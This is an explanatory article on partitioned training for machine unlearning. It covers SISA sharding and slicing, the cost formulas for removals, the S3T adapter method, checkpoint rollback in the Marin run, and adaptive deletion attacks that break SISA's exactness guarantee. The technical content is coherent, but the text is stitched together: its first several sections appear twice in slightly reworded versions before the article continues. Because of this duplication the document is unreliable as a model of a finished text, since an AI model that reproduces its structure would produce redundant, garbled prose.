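# Partitioned training for cheap data removal, and how it fails when the data does not divide cleanly

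## What partitioned training promises and what it assumes about the data

Partitioned training lets the developer of a machine-learning model later remove some of its training data with little computation. The developer divides the data, or the parameters that learn from it, into parts and keeps the parts from influencing each other during training. When someone withdraws data, the developer retrains or discards only the part that learned from it. The technique belongs to machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The usual motive is privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, though copyright and safety have become motives too.

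The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, an American company that sells facial-recognition software, and did not tell the users. The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with OkCupid on 30 March 2026. The settlement did not require deletion, as Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* points out, but Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and told a congresswoman's office on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on it. Deleting a whole model certainly removes the photos' influence, but it also destroys whatever the model learned from other people's data.

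Most withdrawals are much smaller than this. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email from the UK Biobank telling researchers that some participants no longer want their data used. The Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. Scrapping all these classifiers or retraining them from scratch whenever a volunteer leaves would be far too expensive. Data that must be removed together is called a removal unit. Here it is one volunteer's records, but it could also be a single record, a whole website or a topic. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set.

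### Why subtraction fails

A developer can subtract a record from some models. The weights of a linear regression depend on the data only through two sums, and each record contributes one term to each sum, so the developer can subtract those terms and solve for the weights again. According to Ginart and colleagues, this takes on the order of d² operations, where d is the number of input features. Removing a record from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored records, is even easier because the developer only has to delete the record.

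The trick fails for neural networks, which learn by stochastic gradient descent. Each training step takes a small random batch of records, calculates the gradient g of the error at the current weights w, and replaces w with w − ηg, where η is a small constant. Suppose a patient's record is in the batch at step 100. A developer could log that record's share of the update and reverse it at the end of training. But the record had already shifted the weights used to calculate the gradients at step 101 and every later step. Reversing the logged update removes the record's direct effect on the weights but leaves its indirect effects through those later gradients.

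Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, because batches come in random order, parallel threads finish in varying order, and many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Unlearning*). So there is also no single "model without this record" to aim for, and comparing two sets of weights does not reveal whether they came from the same data.

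For that reason the standard definition compares distributions of models. Write D for the retain set and d for the forget set. Train on D and d together, unlearn d, and repeat many times with fresh randomness; this gives one distribution of models. Train on D alone many times and this gives another. Bourtoule and colleagues count a method as unlearning when the two distributions are identical, and this is what "exact unlearning" means throughout. Ginart and colleagues had already written the same condition for a single record i as

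A(D₋ᵢ) =ᵈ R(D, A(D), i)

where D is now the full dataset, A is the training algorithm, D₋ᵢ is the dataset without record i, R is the deletion operation, and =ᵈ means "equal in distribution". Retraining from scratch on the retain set satisfies it trivially. Only the cost of doing so makes the problem hard.

By this definition, exactness is a property of a procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights. Bourtoule and colleagues offer data owners the training algorithm itself as evidence, and they suggest that regulators could audit the code. Their guarantee also differs from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model. That limit has to be above zero, or the model could not learn anything.

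Approximate unlearning is weaker than exact unlearning. The developer adjusts a trained model until it behaves roughly as if the forget set had been left out of training. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review, gives the formal definition. For every set S of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model is in S may be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model is, plus ζ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Setting both ε and ζ to zero gives exact unlearning. Many approximate methods, which fine-tune, prune or directly edit the weights, have no proven ε or ζ, and content that seems gone can sometimes be recovered.

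### SISA training, step by step

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) is the best-known way to get exact unlearning with less compute than full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced it in the same 2019 paper. Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier on 100,000 labelled photos.

The developer first assigns each photo at random to exactly one of 20 shards, with 5,000 photos in each, and then trains a separate copy of the network, called a constituent model, on each shard. In ordinary distributed training, machines working on different portions of the data constantly exchange gradients, but the constituent models exchange nothing during training. This isolation guarantees that a photo in shard 7 can influence only constituent model 7.

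Within a shard, the developer makes a further division into slices, say five of 1,000 photos. Constituent 7 starts from random weights and trains on slice 1, and the developer saves a checkpoint. Training continues on slices 1 and 2 together, followed by another checkpoint, and so on until the model has trained on all five. (Slicing works for anything that learns by gradient descent. It does nothing for decision trees, because adding data means building the tree again.)

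To classify a new photo, the developer runs all 20 constituents and takes the most common label, or averages their scores. The combining rule should not learn from the training photos, because it would then need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a trained controller that weights some constituents more than others, but judged the gain in accuracy too small to justify retraining it after removals.

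The owner of one photo in shard 7, slice 4 now withdraws it. The developer deletes the photo, discards the two checkpoints that constituent 7 saved after slices 4 and 5, loads the one saved after slice 3, and repeats the last two stages without the photo. The other 19 constituents are unchanged. Retraining involves 4,999 photos where a full run would involve 99,999, so for a single request sharding alone cuts the expected work about twentyfold, and slicing reduces it a little further. The result is exact because constituent 7 has gone through the same procedure as if the photo had never existed, the others never trained on it, and the vote has no trained parameters.

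The developer needs more storage for this (100 checkpoints in the example) and loses accuracy, because each constituent learns from a twentieth of the data. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost under two percentage points on simple tasks and far more on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that methods of this kind depend on how the original model was trained, so nobody can convert a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. The developer has to decide to partition before the first training step, when they may have little idea of who will withdraw which data.

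Other designs isolate data differently. For a graph, such as a network of accounts and the friendships between them, the developer splits the nodes into shards and must decide what to do with links between shards. A mixture of experts is a network whose router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The developer can train each expert on a separate source and later drop one. In a single large model, the developer can reserve certain parameters for a topic, steer what the model learns about that topic into them, and delete them on demand.

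### Two conditions that pull against each other

All of these designs assume that the data has modular structure, meaning that it meets two conditions. Each removal unit must sit in only a few parts, or removing it affects most or all of them. Each part must also be learnable without the others, or training them separately ruins the model. Ginart and colleagues, who list modularity among their design principles for deletion, already hinted at the second condition. They expected modularity to work best when there are many records relative to the dimension of the data, so that each portion still captures the important structure.

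If the 100,000 photos come from 20 websites, 5,000 from each, and one website withdraws, random sharding leaves about 250 of its photos in each shard. These are scattered over all five slices, so every constituent has to be retrained from the beginning and the developer saves nothing. Even a small source can affect many shards. Ten photos scattered at random land in about eight of the 20 shards on average, and a hundred land in nearly all of them.

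The developer could instead give each website its own shard, so that a withdrawal requires retraining on only one shard. But if each website covers a different kind of animal, the constituent trained on the dog site sees only one label and outputs "dog" for any photo. The 20 constituents then output 20 different labels, and every vote is a twenty-way tie. Random shards avoid this because each is a small sample of the whole dataset, but for the same reason they scatter every source across the shards.

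How badly the two conditions conflict depends on the data. If every website carried all the animals in similar proportions, one shard per website would satisfy both. Sharding by website would also work if each website had its own subject and something known in advance, such as which site the user is on, determined which constituent to use. The conflict is a problem when each source is a poor sample of the whole and any of them could be needed to answer a query.

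S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, measured how many shards a removal request touches, using small image and text classifiers. With ten random shards, a typical request touched eight or nine. They then estimated how much each record influences the model's predictions, clustered similar records, and steered the influential ones in each cluster towards the same shard. This reduced the number of shards touched, which they give as 2–4 in one place and 4–5 in another. One of their requests was to remove every cat from a set of ten kinds of images, which is about as favourable to clustering as possible because cats resemble each other. Clustering would probably help much less when a person withdraws an album of cats, cars and boats.

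Their grouping also relies on a preliminary model trained on the full dataset, so records deleted later affected the shard assignments. Strictly speaking, this does not meet the equal-distribution definition unless the developer also redoes the grouping. Grouping by website or country avoids this problem because the developer knows each record's group before any training.

Bourtoule and colleagues tried a milder form of grouping, by how likely people are to ask for deletion. They imagined a company operating in three countries with different attitudes to privacy, and put the users most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. This meant retraining on fewer records, but accuracy was 94.4%, against 95.7% with uniform shards. They also raise a fairness concern, since the people a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw, and grouping them could make its predictions for them worse.

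One could keep grouped shards and recover the lost accuracy through distillation, as S K and colleagues do. While a shard retrains after a removal, it also learns to imitate the averaged outputs of the shards that the removal did not touch. But the shards are then no longer isolated. If shard 3 helped to teach shard 7, and someone later withdraws a record from shard 3, then shard 7 has learned from that record indirectly. S K and colleagues prove that retraining every shard reachable through such teaching restores their guarantee, though this takes more computation. They guarantee only that no deleted record, and nothing computed from one, enters the retraining. They do not claim that the resulting models have the same distribution as models trained from scratch without the record.

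Bourtoule and colleagues suggest starting every constituent from a public base model, meaning one trained on data nobody expects to withdraw. In their test on a 100-class image task, ten constituents that started from a base model trained on ImageNet came within about four percentage points of a single model's accuracy. This seems to me the more promising of the two repairs, since the constituents still exchange nothing.

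## What partitioned training promises and what it assumes about the data

Partitioned training is a way of building a machine-learning model so that its developer can later remove the influence of some training data with little computation. The developer divides the data, or the parameters that learn from it, into parts that don't influence one another during training. When someone withdraws some of the data, the developer retrains or discards only the part that learned from it. The technique belongs to machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The usual motive for unlearning is privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, though copyright and safety have become motives too.

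The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, an American company that sells facial-recognition software. OkCupid did not tell the users. The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with OkCupid on 30 March 2026, which did not require deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Clarifai still certified on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and on 16 April it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on it. Deleting a whole model removes the photos' influence, but it also removes whatever the model learned from other people's data.

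Many withdrawals are much smaller than this. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, telling researchers that some participants no longer want their data used. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on those records, and scrapping or retraining them all whenever a volunteer leaves would be impractical. A removal unit is the data that must be removed together. Here it is all of one volunteer's records, but it could also be a single record, a whole website or a topic. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data that stays.

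### Why subtraction fails

A developer can remove a record's contribution directly from some models. The weights of a linear regression depend on the data only through two sums, and each record adds one term to each sum, so the developer can subtract those terms and solve for the weights again. According to Ginart and colleagues, this takes on the order of d² operations, where d is the number of input features. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored records, so the developer only has to delete the record.

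The trick fails for neural networks, which learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm takes a small random batch of records, calculates the gradient g of the error at the current weights w, and replaces w with w − ηg, where η is a small constant. If a patient's record is in the batch at step 100, a developer could log that record's share of the update and reverse it at the end of training. But the algorithm calculated every later gradient using weights that the record had already shifted. Reversing the logged update removes the record's direct effect on the weights but not its indirect effects through those later gradients.

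The goal of removal is also hard to define. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that batches come in random order, parallel threads finish in varying order, and many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. Two runs on identical data therefore end with different weights, so there is no single "model without this record" to aim for, and comparing two sets of weights does not show whether they came from the same data.

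For that reason the standard definition compares distributions of models. Write D for the retain set and d for the forget set. Train on D and d together, unlearn d, and repeat many times with fresh randomness; this gives one distribution of models. Train on D alone many times and this gives another. Bourtoule and colleagues count a method as unlearning when the two distributions are identical, and this is what "exact unlearning" means throughout. Ginart and colleagues had already written the same condition for a single record i as

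A(D₋ᵢ) =ᵈ R(D, A(D), i)

where D is now the full dataset, A is the training algorithm, D₋ᵢ is the dataset without record i, R is the deletion operation, and =ᵈ means "equal in distribution". Retraining from scratch on the retain set satisfies it trivially. Only the cost of doing so makes the problem hard.

Under this definition, exactness is a property of the procedure that produces a model, and nobody can determine it from the finished weights alone. Bourtoule and colleagues offer data owners the training algorithm itself as evidence, and they suggest that the authorities could audit the code. Their guarantee also differs from differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on a model but cannot reduce it to zero, because the model would then learn nothing.

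Approximate unlearning has a weaker goal than exact unlearning. The developer adjusts a trained model until it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the forget set. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", gives the formal definition. For every set S of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model lands in S may be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model does, plus ζ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Setting both ε and ζ to zero gives exact unlearning. Many approximate methods, which fine-tune, prune or directly edit the weights, have no proven ε or ζ, and content that seems gone sometimes comes back.

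### SISA training, step by step

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training is the best-known way to get exact unlearning with less computation than full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced it in the same 2019 paper. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled photos and wants a classifier.

The developer first assigns each photo at random to one of 20 shards of 5,000 photos each, with no photo in more than one shard. The developer then trains a separate copy of the network, called a constituent model, on each shard. The machines training these models exchange nothing, whereas machines in ordinary distributed training constantly exchange gradients. This isolation guarantees that a photo in shard 7 can influence only constituent model 7.

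Within a shard, the developer makes a further division into slices, say five of 1,000 photos. Constituent 7 starts from random weights and trains on slice 1, and the developer saves a checkpoint. Training continues on slices 1 and 2 together, followed by another checkpoint, and so on until the model has trained on all five. (Slicing works for anything that learns by gradient descent. It does nothing for decision trees, because adding data means building the tree again.)

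To classify a new photo, the developer runs all 20 constituents and takes the most common label or averages their scores. The combining rule should not be fitted to the training photos, since it would then need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a trained controller that weights the constituents differently, but judged the gain in accuracy too small to justify retraining it after removals.

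Now suppose the owner of one photo withdraws it, and the photo is in shard 7, slice 4. The developer deletes it, discards the checkpoints that constituent 7 saved after slices 4 and 5, loads the one saved after slice 3, and repeats the last two stages without the photo. The other 19 constituents stay as they are. Retraining involves 4,999 photos instead of the 99,999 in a full run, so for a single request sharding alone cuts the expected work about twentyfold, and slicing saves a bit more. The result is exact because constituent 7 has gone through the same procedure as if the photo had never existed, the others never trained on it, and the vote has no trained parameters.

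Partitioned training takes more storage (100 checkpoints in the example) and lowers accuracy, because each constituent learns from a twentieth of the data. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost under two percentage points of accuracy on simple tasks and far more on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that such methods depend on how the developer trained the original model, so nobody can convert a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. The developer has to decide to partition before training starts, when they may have little idea who will withdraw which data.

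Other designs isolate data differently. For a graph, such as a network of accounts and the friendships between them, the developer divides the nodes into shards and has to decide what to do with links between shards. A mixture of experts is a network whose router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The developer can train each expert on a separate source and later drop one. In a single large model, the developer can reserve certain parameters for a topic, steer what the model learns about that topic into them, and delete them on demand.

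### Two conditions that pull against each other

All of these designs rely on modular structure in the data. Each removal unit must sit in few parts, or removing it affects much of the model. Each part must also be learnable without the others, or training them separately ruins the model. Ginart and colleagues, who list modularity among their design principles for deletion, hinted at the need for learnable parts. They expected modularity to work best when there are many records relative to the dimension of the data, so that each portion still captures the important structure.

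The 100,000 photos might come from 20 websites, 5,000 from each. If one website withdraws and the shards were assigned at random, each shard holds about 250 of its photos, scattered over all five slices. Every constituent model then has to be retrained from the beginning, and the developer saves nothing. Smaller sources also spread widely. Ten photos scattered at random land in about eight of the 20 shards on average, and a hundred land in practically all of them.

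The developer could instead give each website its own shard, so that a withdrawal would require retraining only one constituent. But if each website covers one kind of animal, the constituent trained on the dog site sees only one label and outputs "dog" for any photo. The 20 constituents then output 20 different labels, and every vote is a twenty-way tie. Random shards avoid this because each contains roughly the same mix of data as the whole dataset, but that also means each website's data is scattered across the shards.

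How badly the two conditions conflict depends on the data. If every website carried all the animals in similar proportions, one shard per website would satisfy both. Each website could also have its own subject if something known in advance, such as which site the user is on, determined which constituent to run. The conflict causes problems when each source is a poor sample of the whole and a query could need any of them.

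S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, split the training data for small image and text classifiers into ten random shards and found that a typical removal request touched eight or nine of them. They then estimated how much each record influences the model's predictions, clustered similar records, and steered the influential ones in each cluster towards the same shard. This reduced the number of shards touched to between two and five (the paper gives 2–4 in one place and 4–5 in another). One of their requests was to remove every cat from a set of ten kinds of images, which suits clustering about as well as any request could, because cats resemble each other. Clustering would probably help much less when a person withdraws an album of cats, cars and boats.

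Their grouping also relies on a preliminary model trained on the full dataset, so records deleted later have already influenced how the data was divided into shards. Strictly speaking, this does not meet the equal-distribution definition unless the developer also redoes the grouping. Grouping by website or country avoids this problem because the developer knows those before any training.

Bourtoule and colleagues tried a milder form of grouping, by how likely people are to ask for deletion. They imagined a company operating in three countries with different attitudes to privacy, and sorted users so that those most likely to withdraw were together in a few small shards. Retraining involved fewer records, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform shards. They also worry that people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw, and that grouping them together could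 make its predictions less fair.

Distillation can recover some of the accuracy lost with grouped shards. In the method of S K and colleagues, a constituent that retrains after a removal also learns to imitate the averaged outputs of the constituents that the removal did not affect. But this lets a record influence constituents outside its own shard. If constituent 3 helped to teach constituent 7, and someone later withdraws a record from shard 3, then constituent 7 has learned from that record indirectly. S K and colleagues prove that retraining every shard reachable through such teaching restores their guarantee, though this requires more retraining. Even then, they guarantee only that no deleted record, and nothing computed from one, enters the retraining, and they do not claim an equal distribution.

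Bourtoule and colleagues suggest starting every constituent from a public base model trained on data nobody expects to withdraw. In their test, ten constituents that started from a base trained on ImageNet came within about four percentage points of a single model's accuracy on a 100-class image task. The constituents still exchange nothing, so the guarantee for their own shards holds. It doesn't cover the base, though, and if someone withdraws data from the base, every constituent built on it must be discarded too.

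### Removing data and removing knowledge

Suppose one of the 20 websites withdraws its photos, some of which show a particular person, and the developer retrains correctly. The system may still recognise that person if other websites carry photos of them. This counts as successful exact unlearning, because the definition requires only a model that could have come from training on the retain set. Bogen and colleagues write "structural removal" instead of "exact unlearning", since readers may take "exact" to mean that the method can perfectly erase anything.

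They argue that removal works on discrete pieces of data that a developer can find and take out before training, but not on patterns that a model learns across many pieces. If a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains, the new model might still generate that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, if a patient withdraws their medical records from a model that also trained on many similar patients, a user who enters the patient's address and demographic details could still get a correct guess about their health.

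Suppressing outputs has the opposite defect. A developer can fine-tune or filter a model so that it rarely produces certain content, but the influence of the original records stays in the weights. Bogen and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a law that explicitly calls for removal. They add that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman probably had to be trained on them.

A topic is therefore much harder to remove than a person or a website, because somebody has to decide which records contain it. Bogen and colleagues show how easily that decision goes wrong. Removing only the official Spiderman images leaves the photos of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue severely damages the model. Partitioning also requires the topic to be confined to a few parts. A developer who discards a virology shard still has to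 test whether the remaining constituents learned the same procedures from the medicine and general-science shards.

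## Estimating how much retraining a removal will cost

The amount of retraining a removal requires depends mainly on how many shards contain the withdrawn records. Bourtoule and colleagues measure this by the number of records the developer has to train on again, because they found on two datasets that training time grows in proportion to that number.

### Batches and single requests

Suppose a dataset has N records in S equal random shards, and the developer waits until people have withdrawn K records before retraining. Each withdrawn record has a 1 − 1/S chance of lying outside any particular shard. All K lie outside it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the developer has to retrain that shard with probability 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. Adding this up over S shards of N/S records, and leaving out the K records that are gone, gives the expected number of records to train on again:

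E[C] = N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

If 100,000 photos are split evenly into 20 shards, withdrawing one photo means retraining on 5% of the data. Withdrawing five means retraining on 23% on average, withdrawing 20 means 64%, and withdrawing 60 means 95%.

The developer could instead retrain after every withdrawal. By the time request i arrives, earlier requests have removed (i − 1)/S records from the average shard, so request i costs N/S − 1 − (i − 1)/S. The total over K requests is

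E[C] = K(N/S − 1) − K(K − 1)/(2S)

which is close to KN/S while K is small compared with N. Twenty photos handled one at a time therefore cost as much as training the whole system once, and 60 cost three times as much. Waiting for a batch is cheaper, but the withdrawn photos go on influencing the deployed model in the meantime.

Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that sharding saves time only while K is below about 3S. Because (1 − 1/S)^S is close to 1/e for any reasonable number of shards, only about e⁻³, or 5%, of the shards avoid retraining at K = 3S. Most of the savings are gone well before that, since the developer already retrains nearly two thirds of the system at K = S.

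They also argue that real requests fall well inside this range, citing work from Google that puts right-to-be-forgotten requests at around one per million records. That comparison overstates the benefit of sharding on large datasets, because the formula depends on the number of withdrawn records, not their share of the data. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would have 1,000 withdrawn, and a developer who removed them in one batch would need well over 300 shards to save a useful amount of retraining.

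Adding shards lowers accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it also leaves more models to train and maintain. It may also save more or less time than the formula predicts. Going from 5 shards to 50 should cut the time to retrain one affected shard tenfold. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), the measured time fell 21-fold on Covertype, a table of forest data, from 3.4 seconds to 0.16, but less than threefold on Adult, a table of census records, from 6.1 milliseconds to 2.2. Fixed overheads probably matter more in these tiny jobs than they would for a large network, but it makes sense to time a few shards before relying on the formula.

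### One request can be a large batch

K is the number of records, and a single request can cover many of them. If a source has 50 documents and the developer placed them at random, they lie in 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5 of the 20 shards on average, so removing them all takes about 92% of the computation of a full retraining. If the developer had put all 50 in one shard, and no other shard contained copies, it would take 5%.

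*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) examines the same limit using the probability that every shard contains at least one withdrawn record. With 60 withdrawn records scattered across 20 shards, this probability is about 36%. On average, it takes 72 withdrawn records to reach every shard.

People may also withdraw their data together. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, imagine a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their novels from a language model. They observe that researchers often test unlearning on uniformly random samples of the training data, which real requests are unlikely to resemble. A developer who plans for a steady trickle of single-record requests would badly underestimate how much retraining the guild's request would require.

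### What slices add

Slices reduce the retraining needed within each affected shard. If each of the five training stages in the photo example makes the same number of passes over its data, the stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of compute, or 15 in total. Removing a photo from slice 4 means repeating the last two stages, which takes 9 units. Removing one from slice 5 takes 5 units, and removing one from slice 1 takes all 15. The average over the five slices is 11 units, or 73% of the shard's training.

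With R slices, a removal repeats on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training. This share is always above two thirds because the last stages use the most data and nearly every removal repeats them. Slicing can therefore speed up a single removal by at most 1.5 times on average, however many checkpoints the developer saves. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the gain levels off beyond about 20 slices.

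Removing several records together from the same shard takes more retraining than removing one, because the developer has to go back to the earliest affected slice. With many slices and k withdrawn records, the expected share of the shard's training that must be redone is 1 − 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is 67% for one record, 83% for two and 90% for three.

Slicing requires extra storage for checkpoints. Bourtoule and colleagues considered this a good trade at the prices of the time, when a gigabyte of cloud storage cost two to six cents a month and the cheapest cloud GPUs started at 25 cents an hour. Developers already save checkpoints regularly, so slicing mostly changes the order in which the model trains on the data.

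Their best-known results combine 20 shards with 50 slices. For each dataset, they removed a batch of about 0.003% of the records and compared the time this took with the time for one full retraining. The table compares their reported speed-ups with those predicted by the formulas above.

| Dataset | Records withdrawn | Predicted, shards only | Predicted, shards and slices | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
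| Mini-ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet) | 4 | 5.4× | 7.9× | 8.01× |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 3.0× | 4.2× | 4.63× |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 1.7× | 2.2× | 2.45× |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.36× |

The predictions are close, so a developer can estimate the saving without training anything. They also explain why ImageNet had the smallest speed-up. Removing 0.003% of a larger dataset means removing more records, and ImageNet's 39 records reach most of the 20 shards. ImageNet is also the hardest of the four tasks, but that affects its accuracy rather than its speed-up.

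### Going back to a checkpoint when bad data turns up late

A developer who never partitioned the data can still use the idea behind slicing if they saved checkpoints and know when the bad data entered training. They load the last checkpoint from before that point and train again without the bad data. This discards everything the model learned after the checkpoint, including what it learned from good data. If the bad data first appeared 90% of the way through, the developer repeats the last tenth of the run.

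This happened to Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its training runs, with a language model of 32 billion parameters. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the cooldown, a final phase in which the developer lowers the learning rate and switches to higher-quality data. During the first cooldown, the team found a fault in how they shuffled the data and contamination from a cached mathematics dataset. Marin's retrospective identifies the contamination as GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team cleaned the data, changed the shuffling method and reran the cooldown, but kept the much longer run before it.

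The developers were lucky that the contamination came in so late. If the same problems had been mixed into the main training data, a rollback would have saved almost no retraining. When fifty documents are placed at random in a run, the first appears on average about 2% of the way in (1/51), so the developers would have had to repeat the other 98%. A rollback avoids much of the retraining only when developers have kept the source out of the early stages. They can do this by adding the sources most likely to cause problems last.

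Developers can also use old checkpoints to remove data approximately, with less compute. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses an earlier checkpoint to work out how the unwanted documents move the weights, then applies the opposite change to the finished model, which avoids repeating the later training. On the RESTOR test, even checkpoints from 500 billion tokens into training gave competitive results. On the TOFU test, checkpoints from 500 billion and 2.2 trillion tokens gave worse results, and only those from about 3.7 trillion tokens onwards did well on every measure. So the developer still needs a checkpoint fairly close to the end of training, and the removal is not guaranteed to be exact.

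### Placing likely deletions together

If a developer can guess who will withdraw, they can put those people's records in the same shards, so that one retraining handles several requests. In the three-country example from Bourtoule and colleagues, one country holds 10% of the records, but its users are ten times as likely to withdraw as those in the largest country, so it produces about half of all requests. If the developer sorts the records by country and cuts them into 20 equal shards, that country's records fill two shards. A batch of 20 requests then affects about 10 shards on average, compared with 13 under random placement. A single request still requires retraining on 5% of the records, because all the shards are the same size.

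Bourtoule and colleagues instead sort the records by probability of withdrawal and fill each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a limit. In their test this produced 19 shards and reduced retraining, but the rule does not reduce retraining by itself. If every shard is equally likely to receive a request, the expected number of records to retrain on per request is the average shard size, N/19, the same as with 19 uniform shards. The same is true for batches of requests. Any reduction has to come from using more shards than the developer otherwise would have.

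Reducing the number of affected shards doesn't always make removal faster. S K and colleagues' clustering method roughly halved the number of shards a request touched, but removal took between 6.7% less and 6.4% more time than with ordinary SISA. On their CIFAR-10 image classifier, one removal took 81 minutes, longer than the 60 minutes ordinary SISA needed to train all ten constituents initially. They report a speed-up of roughly six to seven times for this classifier, but that is relative to a full retraining that takes eight to ten hours. Distillation is probably part of why removals are slow, because the untouched constituents have to make predictions on every batch that a retraining constituent sees.

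*MobText-SISA* (2025), a method for logs of people's movements, deliberately spreads similar records across the shards to protect accuracy, so withdrawing a group of similar records would affect more shards than if they were grouped together.

### Switching slices off

Even a small retraining job can interrupt a service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) proposes S3T, a system that postpones retraining for as long as possible. It starts from a pretrained network with fixed weights and adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to its layers. The adapter in the final layer trains on slice 1. The adapter one layer below then trains on slices 1 and 2 while the final layer's adapter stays frozen, and so on down the network.

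If someone withdraws a record from slice 3, the developer switches off the adapter first trained on slice 3 and every adapter trained after it. The earlier adapters were trained without the record, so they stay in use. The model gets somewhat worse but remains online.

A withdrawal from slice 1 would disable every adapter. To guard against this, the developer trains several sets of adapters before deployment, each with the slices in a different order, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a withdrawal from slice 1, the developer uses the 2-3-4-1 set, which still has three working adapters. After a later withdrawal from slice 2, they switch to the 3-4-1-2 set, which has two. They retrain only when no working adapters remain.

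Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the expected number of requests S3T handles before a full retraining grows as mL log(m·min(B, L)), where m is the number of shards, L the number of slices and B the number of orders. For SISA it grows as mL log m. Training more than L orders therefore doesn't postpone the full retraining further, but it does raise the chance that a better model survives each request. With 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, it spent 2.8 times less time on deletion than SISA. With eight orders, the developer has to fine-tune every shard eight times before deployment.

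Slices that are more likely to lose records should come last. Suppose the probabilities that the next withdrawal comes from slices 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One withdrawal then leaves an average of 0.6 working slices in the order 1-2-3 and 1.4 in the order 3-2-1.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe S3T as exact because no active part of the model has trained on the deleted record. This criterion is weaker than the equal-distribution definition, because retraining on the retain set would leave all the adapters working, while S3T has fewer. As with any method built on a public base model, the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

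### When people choose what to withdraw after seeing the model

The formulas for how much retraining a removal needs, and the proof that SISA is exact, assume that people decide what to withdraw without regard to how the model behaves. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that the proof fails without this assumption. The assumption could be violated if security researchers published an attack that exposes a particular group of people in the training data, and those people then asked for deletion. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of an attack on a minority group.

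Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset that contains every example exactly twice. The developer splits it at random into three shards. Each constituent model is a lookup table that returns the right label for examples in its shard and a blank for anything else. The majority vote is right only when the two copies of an example are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If someone then queries the system and deletes every example it labels correctly, all the remaining examples have both copies in one shard, so the system gets every one of them wrong. A developer who retrained from scratch on the remaining data would shuffle it again and get about two thirds right.

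The problem comes from the shuffle, in which the developer assigns records to shards once, before training. The model's answers reveal something about that assignment. If people choose deletions based on those answers, their choices depend on the shards, and the remaining records are no longer a random split. No constituent model has learned from a deleted record, but the system's distribution differs from the one that retraining from scratch would give, and an observer could infer something about what people deleted.

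They also attacked neural networks trained on three sets of small images, with two or six shards and with the constituents made public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attackers guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose constituent was most confident in its correct label. They then deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards, and checked whether the constituents for those shards were less accurate than the others. After a fresh shuffle, this would happen half the time. With ordinary SISA, the rate differed significantly from half, which shows that the models had not come from the distribution that retraining would give.

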